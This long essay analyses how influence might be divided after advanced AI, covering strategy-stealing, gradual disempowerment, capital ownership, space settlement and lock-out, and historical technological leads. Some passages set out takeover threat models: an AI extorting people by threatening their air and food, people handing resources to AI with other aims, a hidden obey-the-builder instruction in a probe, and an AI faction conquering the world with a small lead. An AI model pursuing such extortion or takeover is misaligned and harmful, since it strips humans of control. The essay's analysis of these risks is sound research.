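Christiano does not think the strategy-stealing assumption is exactly true, and he lists ways it could fail. The most obvious is that people may not know how to build AI that pursues their aims as competently as another AI pursues its own. People are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten their air and food, and they would have no similar threat to make in return. Some groups may be easier than others to extort or to persuade out of their values. A group that doesn't mind risking a catastrophe can take gambles that a more careful one would refuse.

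Human groups can differ in these ways too. Pacifists cannot copy a strategy that depends on weapons, and a group that refuses to create digital workers who might suffer cannot copy a company that creates billions of them.

A group can also lose long-term influence by caring about the present. Suppose a group with 1 per cent of resources invests only a tenth of them in long-term influence, while everyone else invests everything. Its share of long-term influence falls to about 0.1 per cent. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage for those who care more about the long term, since the group could keep its smaller share from then on. The researcher Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still deprive people of much of the universe's potential value to them, especially if they would later wish they had cared more about the future.

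Dai also doubts that an AI could both respect its user's wishes and compete successfully. An obedient AI may be unable to use a complicated strategy if its user makes mistakes or cannot understand it. Christiano answers that the AI should act on what its user would want after reflection, such as to make money while remaining in control of it. That would help a group with poor judgement but good AI. But he accepts that some people may hand their resources to an AI with other aims because it seems like a good idea at the time.

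### Influence that drains away

The arguments about copying and patience assume that a group has resources of its own to invest. But most people's main asset is their labour, which AI might make much less valuable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose nearly all their influence this way even if AI improved steadily and no AI system tried to seize power.

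They begin with why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People vote, strike and choose what to buy. Less visibly, companies and states depend on their labour. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Businesses produce what people want largely because people have earned the money to pay for it.

If AI does the work more cheaply, most of the money now spent on wages goes elsewhere. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that insist on careful human oversight lose customers to companies that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to do without AI later. When people try to use politics to protect their economic position, the companies that profit from automation can use their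 growing wealth to influence politics too.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people become richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy. Relative disempowerment might suit people with satiable values, but it would be a disaster for people with linear values, even though they would be getting richer.

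Having many powers does little to prevent this. If five countries compete and one limits automation to protect its workers, the other four may outgrow it. A single world government could slow automation everywhere at once, although it would have other ways to ignore its citizens.

This kind of loss happens gradually, without a clear date. Suppose workers could cost the rest of society 60 per cent of output by going on strike, and automation reduces that threat by a tenth each year. After 20 years, it is about 7 per cent of output, and after 40 years it is less than 1 per cent. The unions may still exist and employers may still meet them, but nobody could name the year in which they lost their chance to bargain, because their power declined a little every year.

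A gradual loss of leverage is in some ways worse than a deadline. People who know that a treaty conference ends in December have a reason to agree by November, but if their leverage instead falls by a tenth each year, waiting one more year always seems to do little harm. A long transition could therefore include many rounds of bargaining but only a few in which most people could gain much.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance. He points out that in the story every feedback loop makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the process might branch, stop or reverse.

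He also thinks that expectations alone could cause a sudden break. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect to lose their leverage in ten years might use it now. A gradual change in technology could then produce a short political crisis that settled a great deal, and the outcome would depend on who was organised when it came. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but weaker ones to expect it to succeed. People would be best able to resist early on, when the harm was hardest to see.

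Some human work might also keep its value. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Patel asks the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell what will stay scarce as AI advances. One candidate is the "relational sector", meaning services that people value because another person provides them. A group whose members did such work would keep some leverage if they did it for the people who controlled most resources, but very little if they did it only for one another.

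### Who owns the capital

People who can no longer sell their labour might still live on what they own. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask how ownership would change once machines can do all work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when production needed both tools and workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital built up, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Once robots can use the extra hammers, building up capital no longer limits inequality in this way.

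Almost everything would then eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved the most. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent of households already own 54 per cent of household-owned stocks, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Poorer families have much of their wealth in houses, which don't help produce robots or chips. The people who hold a moral view could therefore be half of all Americans but own only a tiny share of the assets that matter.

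Small investors might also be unable to buy into the fastest-growing companies. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel recommend unusually large risks for anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future and isn't already rich, though they warn that most who take them will go bust. That could be reasonable for a group with linear values, since a small chance of a very large share may be worth more to it than a safe but tiny one. A group with satiable values would be risking something it needs.

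Poor countries would face the same problem. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, mainly because imported machines and methods made their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, this source of growth disappears. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income.

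In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital's share of income would ever reach 100 per cent. It might rise from 30 to 70 per cent and then stop. If workers remain useful at all, the share can approach 100 per cent only if capital keeps earning enough to cover depreciation and keep people saving, however much capital has already accumulated.

Rapid progress makes that harder by making equipment obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics processors used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value each year. If savers also want a 4 per cent return, such capital must produce about 34 per cent of its value every year, forever. Albrecht is right that this condition is demanding, and his middle case would leave workers with real bargaining power. But even a 70 per cent capital share would be a great loss to groups whose members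 own almost nothing.

Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* also questions whether today's owners would keep their position. European aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the land and much of the political power. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force, even in countries where the change was peaceful. Factories and railways had become the most valuable assets, and new industrialists who reinvested their profits overtook the aristocrats. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital in the same way. Buying a little of everything might not protect today's owners, since even now nobody can buy a share of every start-up.

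One reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another replied that people notice the families that stayed rich and forget the rest. Both can be right, since a family can stay comfortable while its share of national wealth collapses. A third reader thought that AI could change the outcome, because nobles who owned 10 per cent of the capital would probably have kept that share if 10 per cent of industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to making them richer. This is the strategy-stealing assumption again, which depends on people having AI that reliably serves them.

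Trammell and Patel see redistributing capital as essentially the only way for governments to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They think this should be easier than today in that nobody would need high pay to motivate them to work hard. It would be harder in that higher returns would let owners shift their capital to lower-tax countries faster. Suppose an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and then puts all new investment in one of them. At a return of 5 per cent, that country holds twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade. At 100 per cent, it does so within a year. The tax would be easier to avoid with many competing powers, so it would work best if they all agreed on it. Heavy taxes on capital would also slow growth, and Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview with Trammell, covers the related question of whether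 autocracies could outgrow democracies. Albrecht adds that as long as workers are still useful, such taxes would reduce their wages by leaving them with less equipment.

Redistribution also requires a government that still answers to people without capital. Trammell and Patel argue that citizens might keep enough power to demand a say, because power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. A member of Kulveit's group replied that biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to remove the people who could make it. This reply is persuasive about the distant future, but during the transition, while officials and soldiers are still human, citizens would have more leverage to get redistribution written into law.

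### Competition against costly values

A group that keeps its capital may still see its share of the world's wealth shrink if it spends some of its income on what it values. Suppose two groups each own half the world and earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of its income on art, worship and care for the old. The second group grows at 16 per cent a year, so its share falls to about 16 per cent after 50 years and to about 3 per cent after 100. The first group, like the patient investor, gains share by postponing spending on what it values.

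In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition could remove much of what makes life worthwhile. Beings without play, love or conscious experience might multiply faster than beings that spend resources on them. Hanson describes a milder version in *The Age of Em* (2016), which is about a future economy run by software copies of human brains. Because copying them is cheap, competition pushes their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them, and most of them work most of the time. Hanson thinks their lives could still be well worth living, so he and Bostrom disagree partly about how bad such a result would be.

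In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the risk that evolutionary forces, rather than human choice, determine the future. This could happen even if nearly everyone had the same moral view, and without a dictator or final treaty ending humanity's chance to choose. Many independent powers might still exist, but each would have learned to behave like the most successful competitor.

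The best reply is that many values can be satisfied later. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible can spend centuries building factories and create those lives afterwards. Altruists may also save more than other people because they care about future people, in which case competition could favour them. But competition favours patient people whatever their goals, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people can be extremely patient and still have the wrong values.

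Other values have to be acted on now. A community that rests one day in seven has to rest this week, and a person who wants to help people who are poor today cannot do it in 300 years. People with such values would lose share in a long competition even if they invested wisely the rest of the time. They might not mind much if their values are satiable and they can keep what they have, which is easier when defence has the advantage over attack. Otherwise they would need the powers to agree on limits to competition, such as a common day of rest for machines as well as people. Bostrom thought that controlling this kind of evolution would require a singleton. A treaty among several powers might be enough, but only if it bound them all closely enough that they acted as one on that question.

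### What a majority can forbid

A group may have wealth, patience and secure property and still be unable to use its resources as it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that under majority rule, a majority could ban something it has little use for but a minority values highly. For example, most voters might lose nothing from a law against creating new kinds of digital minds, while the law might rule out almost everything that total utilitarians hope for.

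Suppose 99 voters would each gain 1 unit from a ban and one voter would lose 1,000. A majority vote would pass the ban, although the total loss is about ten times the total gain. The one voter could pay each of the others 2 units to vote against it and still be 802 units better off than under the ban. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligent AI will find and arrange many such deals at very little cost. For example, they suggest that people who care about the welfare of digital beings might persuade an indifferent majority to protect those beings if doing so is cheap.

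Most democracies ban vote buying, though, so the deal would have to go through parties and legislation. The deal is also much harder to make when the majority objects on principle, because someone who thinks a practice is wrong may see a payment to allow it as an insult.

Bans can also change what a minority wants. In the nineteenth century, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, which was one of its defining features. The American government put intense pressure on the Church to end the practice, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation that members should give it up. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. A group can therefore prosper while losing the value that once set it apart.

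Several independent powers can protect a minority in a way a single state cannot, because its members can move from one to another. Some Mormon families moved to Mexico to keep their plural marriages. In an automated economy, a group could move its capital even more easily than its members. This protection lasts only while the powers have different laws. If they agree on common rules to prevent extortion, tax capital or slow down competition, they will also have the means to impose a universal ban on something a minority values.

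## Space settlement as a later point at which shares become fixed

A minority that can move between countries has some protection as long as it has somewhere else to go. In the long run, almost all the places to go are in space, and whoever settles a star system first may be able to keep it. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes this as a way for shares to become fixed even if no single power dominates the rest. He assumes that advanced AI is reasonably likely to bring explosive technological progress, but the same could happen after a slow transition. Ten powers could bargain as equals on Earth for fifty years and then fix their shares permanently by dividing up the star systems.

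The argument depends on two claims. The first is that nearly all resources lie beyond Earth, so whoever gets them gets nearly everything. The second is that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case conquest would no longer change who owns them and the first allocation could last indefinitely.

### What it would take to reach other galaxies

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson says that using the rest could raise output about a billionfold, unless raw materials ran out first. The other stars within reach would add far more.

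In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy that people could ever reach. They assumed that humans will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and anything else its makers want. They assumed a 30-gram replicator, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak tree. They repeated the calculation with a 500-tonne replicator, the weight in a cautious design from 1980.

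The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from Mercury. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They would use a tenth of the energy to launch material into space and take five years to turn each batch into new collectors, which would send back power for more digging. The robots would take the whole planet apart in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

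Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers lose half the energy they receive. The probes carry fuel only to slow down at their destination.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time using the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
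| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times allow for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take about 940 to 11,400 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. If there were ten times as much large dust between galaxies, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the Milky Way and its neighbours. That would leave far less to divide, though still more than 10^11 stars.

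### How soon settlement could begin

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill guesses that widespread settlement may begin only a few years after people realise it is coming. Armstrong and Sandberg's longer figure, 31 years for the whole planet, depends heavily on the five years they allow for processing each batch of material. If processing took one year, a similar calculation gives roughly ten years.

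Launches could also begin before the whole swarm is built. On their assumptions, launching one fission probe takes about 10^21 joules, or a little more than a year and a half of humanity's present energy use. After ten doublings of the energy supply, the same launch would take about 14 hours of the larger supply.

If industry and its energy supply double every year, ten doublings take a decade. At the 3.5 per cent annual growth that the median economist expected even with very capable AI, ten doublings would take about two centuries. The speed of takeoff therefore strongly affects when the division of space begins, though that division could fix shares after either a fast or a slow takeoff.

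There may also be commercial reasons to build industry in space much earlier. Solar panels in some orbits can collect five to seven times as much usable energy per square metre as panels on the ground. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, launch costs fell from roughly $50,000 to less than $1,500 per kilogram over four decades. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* estimates that orbital data centres could become competitive at launch costs of around $100 per kilogram, perhaps within three to five years. One reader of that piece puts the chance of reaching that price by 2032 below 5 per cent.

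### What a small group gets under three rules

Suppose a group has 2 per cent of the world's wealth, 5 per cent of its people and no way to launch anything into space. Its values are linear, so it wants as many distant galaxies as it can get.

Under a rule of first come, first served, the group gets nothing unless somebody else agrees to carry its probes. Once the swarm existed, 2 per cent of its power would be enough for the group to send fission probes to all 116 million galaxies in about 25 hours. But the group would also need access to a launcher, and the launcher's owners might prefer to keep the galaxies for themselves.

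An early start matters much more for nearby stars than for distant galaxies. A probe travelling at half the speed of light reaches a star ten light years away in 20 years, so a rival who starts 30 years later cannot get there first. At the same speed, a probe takes about two billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe. A rival who starts 30 years later can still arrive first with a probe that is two millionths of one per cent faster. A leader who wants the distant galaxies therefore has to keep its probes faster than any rival's or prevent others from launching.

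In an auction, the group's share depends on how much everyone else wants to spend. If others care mostly about the Milky Way, they may bid very little for other galaxies.

| Rule | What others do | Group's share of distant galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Refuse to carry its probes | 0% |
| Auction | Spend all their wealth on galaxies | 2% |
| Auction | Spend a tenth of their wealth | 17% |
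| Auction | Spend a hundredth of their wealth | 67% |
| Agreed equal division | Give each living person the same claim | 5% |

The auction figures assume that the group spends everything and that all galaxies cost the same. They also depend on when the auction happens. If rapid growth elsewhere had already cut the group's wealth to 0.2 per cent of the total, and others spent a tenth of theirs, the group would get about 2 per cent of the galaxies instead of 17. MacAskill worries that an auction could let whoever is richest at the time make their economic power permanent. A buyer without rockets would also need a guarantee that someone would deliver its probes.

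An agreed division could avoid these problems, but people would have to agree on who counts. MacAskill asks about future generations, digital people and people who do not value distant stars at all. If others created nine digital citizens for every living human and every citizen had an equal claim, a group with 5 per cent of the claims would be left with 0.5 per cent.

The parties might also divide space according to strength and call the result fair. *Space Pirates, or, Subsidizing Industrial Sabotage in Outer Space* (Davies, Francois and Polanco, 2024) models governments negotiating an agreement to outlaw conflict between space companies. A government that has helped its companies become better at sabotage can demand better terms. A group with no presence in space cannot threaten sabotage, so it would depend on a government or on widely accepted principles for protection.

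A group with satiable values would need only a rule that guaranteed it a small minimum, perhaps a single galaxy.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Davidson argues that a country that had outgrown the others could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space. Suppose a country reaches 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better, and takes 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and materials while it is ahead. The others would still have only a tenth of those resources after their technology caught up.

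This works even if each country takes space resources in proportion to its output. Davidson leaves open the harder question of whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 90 per cent of those resources. Other countries would have good reason to resist if they expected to be at its mercy afterwards. But the leading country might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty on Earth, or the first industry in space might have an advantage that later arrivals could not overcome.

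A head start in space could increase a bloc's final share of resources. Suppose two blocs begin industries there in the ratio 60 to 40, and each industry doubles every year until all resources are claimed. If both start together, the larger bloc ends with 60 per cent. If it starts about 2.6 years earlier, its industry has grown sixfold when the other begins, and the final ratio is 360 to 40, or 90 per cent to 10. The smaller bloc could avoid this by copying a better method of growth or stopping the leader's expansion.

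In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson guesses that growth on Earth alone might give one power a decisive advantage before space mattered. Settling space would then only make that advantage permanent. Another reader doubts that one actor could permanently dominate the asteroid belt, because power and data are hard to send over such distances and radiation damages equipment. These are serious problems for present-day machines, but they are less likely to stop a civilisation that has had years of superintelligent engineering.

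### Keeping rivals on the ground

A leader could try to keep its advantage by stopping others from leaving Earth. Launch capacity is already unusually concentrated. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) reports that SpaceX launches nearly 80 per cent of all payload sent into space. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why the company's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 per cent of global capacity.

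In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) describe a "soft lock-out", in which a leader with such an advantage takes the most useful places first, for example by filling valuable orbits with data centres or occupying the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that this would add about $49 billion to $73 billion to the cost of building a comparable presence in space, which might otherwise be $1 trillion. A large rival could easily afford the extra 5 to 7 per cent, so soft lock-out would slow it down without excluding it.

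In "hard lock-out", the leader puts interceptors in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets as they take off. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system aimed at today's fixed launch sites would cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States is already pursuing a similar system, Golden Dome, for missile defense. An invited physics talk, *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, calls this kind of interception technically challenging and enormous.

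Rivals could launch many rockets at once, attack the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. They could also use jamming, hacking or ground-based lasers. Some countries are already considering similar methods. The Space Review describes leaked documents about a partnership between Russia and China to develop weapons against SpaceX's Starlink satellites, including cheap weapons that could each destroy many satellites.

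Deliberately filling orbits with debris seems less promising for a would-be monopolist. Stone and colleagues report that earlier Forethought research found it ineffective. *Could space debris block access to outer space* argues that the attacker would have to launch the material secretly before anyone stopped it, and that rivals could add shielding to their rockets without adding too much weight.

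Stone and colleagues put the chance that lock-out gives a first mover a decisive strategic advantage at about 5 per cent. They give about 85 per cent to a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still overcome, and about 10 per cent to a future in which power in space reflects power on Earth. These estimates are reassuring for a country such as China, but much less so for a small religious or philosophical movement, which could lose its chance to settle space even if several great powers kept theirs. Parrack expects the United States to build the means of excluding rivals but hold back from using them, so access might depend on the choices of whoever governed the country at the time.

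### Whether the first allocation would last

Defence-dominance has never lasted on Earth. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trench warfare favoured defenders only until attackers found new weapons. Attackers may already have the advantage in orbit. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas mention the "perceived offense dominance" of military competition there in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*.

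Attacking another star system is much harder than attacking a satellite, because an invader has to bring equipment across light years and slow it down on arrival. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fission rocket travelling at half the speed of light needs about a million tonnes at launch for every tonne it delivers, while the defender can draw on the resources of a whole star. But the defender's advantage depends on propulsion technology. An antimatter rocket travelling at 80 per cent of light speed needs only about seven tonnes at launch for each tonne it delivers.

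An attacker that wants only to destroy does not need to slow down. One kilogram moving at 99 per cent of light speed carries about as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT. Star systems might therefore be very hard to capture but easy to damage. Owners could hold their territory against invasion but still lose some of its value to extortion.

Even if territory never changed hands, the settlers might stop pursuing their founders' values. Hanson has argued that settlement in many short jumps would favour colonies that expanded fast and used up everything they found. Armstrong and Sandberg think that sending the first probes straight to distant galaxies would greatly reduce this selection pressure. If the probes' descendants then spread through each galaxy, there may be only two or three generations of replicators between Earth and the last star settled.

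That is a good answer to competition between generations, but it does not rule out change within a single generation. A settlement could last for billions of years, far longer than any institution people have tested. Its AI might need to learn from its surroundings, and checks against an original copy would work only if the settlement kept making them. A group could formally keep its full share while its distant representatives used the resources for something it would hate.

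Later trade could also change the result. MacAskill accepts that owners might sell or give away star systems, but expects the final allocation to depend heavily on the first. The galaxies bargain might be an exception, since it could give a minority with linear values far more than its original share. But it would work only if the first allocation gave that minority something to trade and the other owners had satiable values.

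Distance also limits trade. An offer sent to a galaxy a billion light years away takes at least a billion years to arrive, and the expansion of the universe will eventually leave some settlements unable to contact one another. Most trades in distant galaxies would therefore have to happen before departure, or between representatives who travelled together. A guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours argues that people may want to set some rules for all their descendants before they become too dispersed to coordinate.

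### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or by any other means. If governments followed this rule strictly, none could claim another star system.

The treaty is much less clear about private companies and the materials they extract. The Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* explains that American law allows a company to own what it mines from an asteroid, but not the asteroid itself. On a small scale, this resembles fishing in international waters. But if the same principle applied to planets, a company with machines that could take Mercury apart could end up owning all of its material without ever owning the planet.

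A country could also control a site without formally claiming it. The Artemis Accords, non-binding agreements led by the United States, encourage "safety zones" around space activities to prevent interference. An article in War on the Rocks reports concern that countries could use these zones to claim territory in practice. The Outer Space Treaty has no enforcement mechanisms, according to the Hoover Institution, and a state can leave it on one year's notice. The Hoover Institution expects the first country with a lasting presence on the Moon to have great influence over the rules there.

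### How delay could lengthen the window

MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale use of space resources, for example by requiring international approval for travel beyond the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg regard even the 11,400 years in their slowest launch as insignificant on a cosmic scale, so a century of negotiation should matter little to a patient group that wants distant galaxies.

Delay could also help followers regain their bargaining power. If the leader cannot take resources in space, its industry can grow to only about a billionth of the size that all of the Sun's energy would allow. Others can then catch up while the most valuable resources remain unclaimed. This helps countries that still have their own industries much more than it helps people who have already lost their labour, their vote and their property, since those people may have no more influence after a hundred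 years of delay than before it.

Leading countries might accept a restriction more readily if it applied only in circumstances they considered unlikely. MacAskill suggests rules that take effect once an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. The second trigger would need careful wording, because ordinary satellite business could set it off. Stone and colleagues estimate that the space industry already makes up about 0.6 per cent of the world economy, mostly because of services such as communications and navigation.

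Temporary rules can also make agreement easier. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

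But nobody can renegotiate a launch in the same way, because a probe travelling at half the speed of light is almost impossible to recall. A temporary rule would have to forbid departures until people agreed on a division, or require probes to wait for instructions after they arrived. MacAskill notes that a probe could build radio telescopes at its destination to receive them. At half the speed of light, a probe would take 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away. A message sent 1,000 years after the launch would arrive at the same time, so people on Earth could use those 1,000 years to decide who should own the star.

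Everyone would have to trust that the probe would obey the agreed message and no other. The powers could use the methods of inspection and AI enforcement they might use for treaties on Earth, but they would have to finish checking the probe before launch. Groups that can't launch probes would need to take part in the inspection too, because a hidden instruction to obey only the builder would give the builder the star.

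## How long technological leads have lasted, in history and in AI today

A country or company that leads in AI could shut rivals out of space or dictate terms on Earth, but only if its lead lasts long enough and it chooses to do so. Past leads in industry and weapons give some evidence on both points. The size of the lead in AI is now measured often, but no leader has yet tried to use it to shut out rivals or dictate terms.

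### Britain in the Industrial Revolution

Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world uses Britain as a precedent because its share of world output rose about eightfold. But the economic historian Angus Maddison put that share at only about 1 per cent in 1500 and a little over 9 per cent in 1900, so even in 1900 more than nine-tenths of world output came from elsewhere.

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods to itself. From 1718 Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers, and from 1774 it banned exports of some textile machinery. Kokotajlo writes that spies and entrepreneurs got past the customs officials. The best-known case is Samuel Slater, who memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines, sailed to America in 1789 and had copies running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Arkwright had patented his machine in 1769, so this part of the British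 lead lasted about twenty years. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

Britain's wider industrial lead lasted longer. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2 per cent in 1750 to 23 per cent in 1880. The United States had overtaken Britain by 1900, and Germany had done so by 1913. For much of the nineteenth century, Britain had the most advanced industry in the world but could not dictate to France, Russia or the United States. Kokotajlo argues that this was because a few countries were always close to the front and kept one another in check. He thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had let it.

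For people outside that small group, the lead was decisive. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War and took Hong Kong in 1842. When the European powers met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, no African government took part. Many powers existed throughout this period, and they bargained with one another constantly, often over other people's land. Anyone who hopes that a multipolar transition will give minorities many chances has to explain why minorities would be included in the bargaining this time.

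### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had the bomb.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American offer to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

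The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bomb banned and existing stocks destroyed before any system of control was set up, and it refused to give up its veto. Each side was asking the other to go first, which is the commitment problem again. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union already had its own bomb project, so it had little reason to accept permanent inspection in order to end an American advantage it expected to be temporary.

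The United States did not attack either. Some people wanted it to use its monopoly while it could, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. But the United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, its public had just been through a world war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Even the threat of the bomb did not stop Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June.

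The American stockpile had grown to around two hundred bombs by the end of 1949, so a monopoly that lasted until 1955 might have been very different from the one that ended in 1949. American officials also overestimated how much time they had. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the test would most likely happen in mid-1953.

Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He takes this as evidence that a lead can survive espionage. Soviet scientists had the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the country still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants, which caused the delay. Similarly, someone who stole an AI design would still need the chips and power stations to use it.

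### How far behind the second and third countries were

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a table of strategic technology races, including nuclear weapons and spaceflight. The dates of four of these races show how much the size of a lead depends on which follower is compared with the leader.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 4 years later | Britain, 7 years after the first |
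| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 9 months later | Britain, 5 years after the first |
| Satellite on its own rocket | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 4 months later | France, 8 years after the first |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 3 weeks later | China, 42 years after the first |

The second country was never more than about four years behind, mostly because it had been running its own programme all along. These gaps are therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to copy something from scratch. They can also understate how far behind the follower was. The Soviet hydrogen device of 1953 was a weaker design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable bomb until 1955.

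A country that was not racing could be decades behind, and most countries still cannot do any of these four things. So the leaders can be close to each other and still be far ahead of everyone else.

### Conquest with a small technical advantage

Both Britain and the United States had strong rivals. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, has also collected cases in which small forces with modest technical advantages defeated empires.

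Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons. Kokotajlo attributes these victories to better technology and experience with this kind of campaign, since the Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for a century. He concludes that a small AI faction might not need a huge technical lead to take over the world.

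The usual objection is that disease had weakened the defenders. Macmillan's history textbook *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox did as much as military strength to let Cortés take the Aztec capital. Smallpox had also killed an Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Even a 90 per cent loss of population would have left the defenders far more numerous than the Spaniards, but a society that loses most of its people also loses its harvests, officials and chain of command, so its strength may fall by much more than 90 per cent. Another Macmillan textbook reports that historians have emphasised a combination of factors, which seems right.

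Disease does not explain Albuquerque's success, but his case is weak evidence that a small force can take everything, because he took ports and left the large inland empires standing.

The other objection is that Cortés's force was not really small. By the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, on Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies who resented Aztec rule. The allies won the war, and the Spanish then broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region, although Tlaxcala, the most important ally, kept some privileges. Mexico's many independent powers helped the Spanish, who could always find one that hated another.

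These conquests also took longer than their most famous episodes. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in an afternoon, but rebellions and fighting among the Spaniards continued until 1572. People living through those forty years might have seen several chances to reverse the result. The rebel leader Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but still failed to retake the capital.

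### Why AI might not follow these cases

One case of restraint is weak evidence of what leaders usually do. Even if half of all governments would use a nuclear monopoly to conquer their rivals, a single monopoly would still have a 50% chance of ending peacefully.

Earlier leaders also depended on large numbers of people. Cortés needed allies, Britain governed India largely with Indian soldiers, and an American president in 1946 needed a public willing to fight. Advanced AI might remove that need, and past restraint would then be a poor guide to how a leader would act. But a leader today would face nuclear-armed rivals, unlike Cortés or the United States in 1946.

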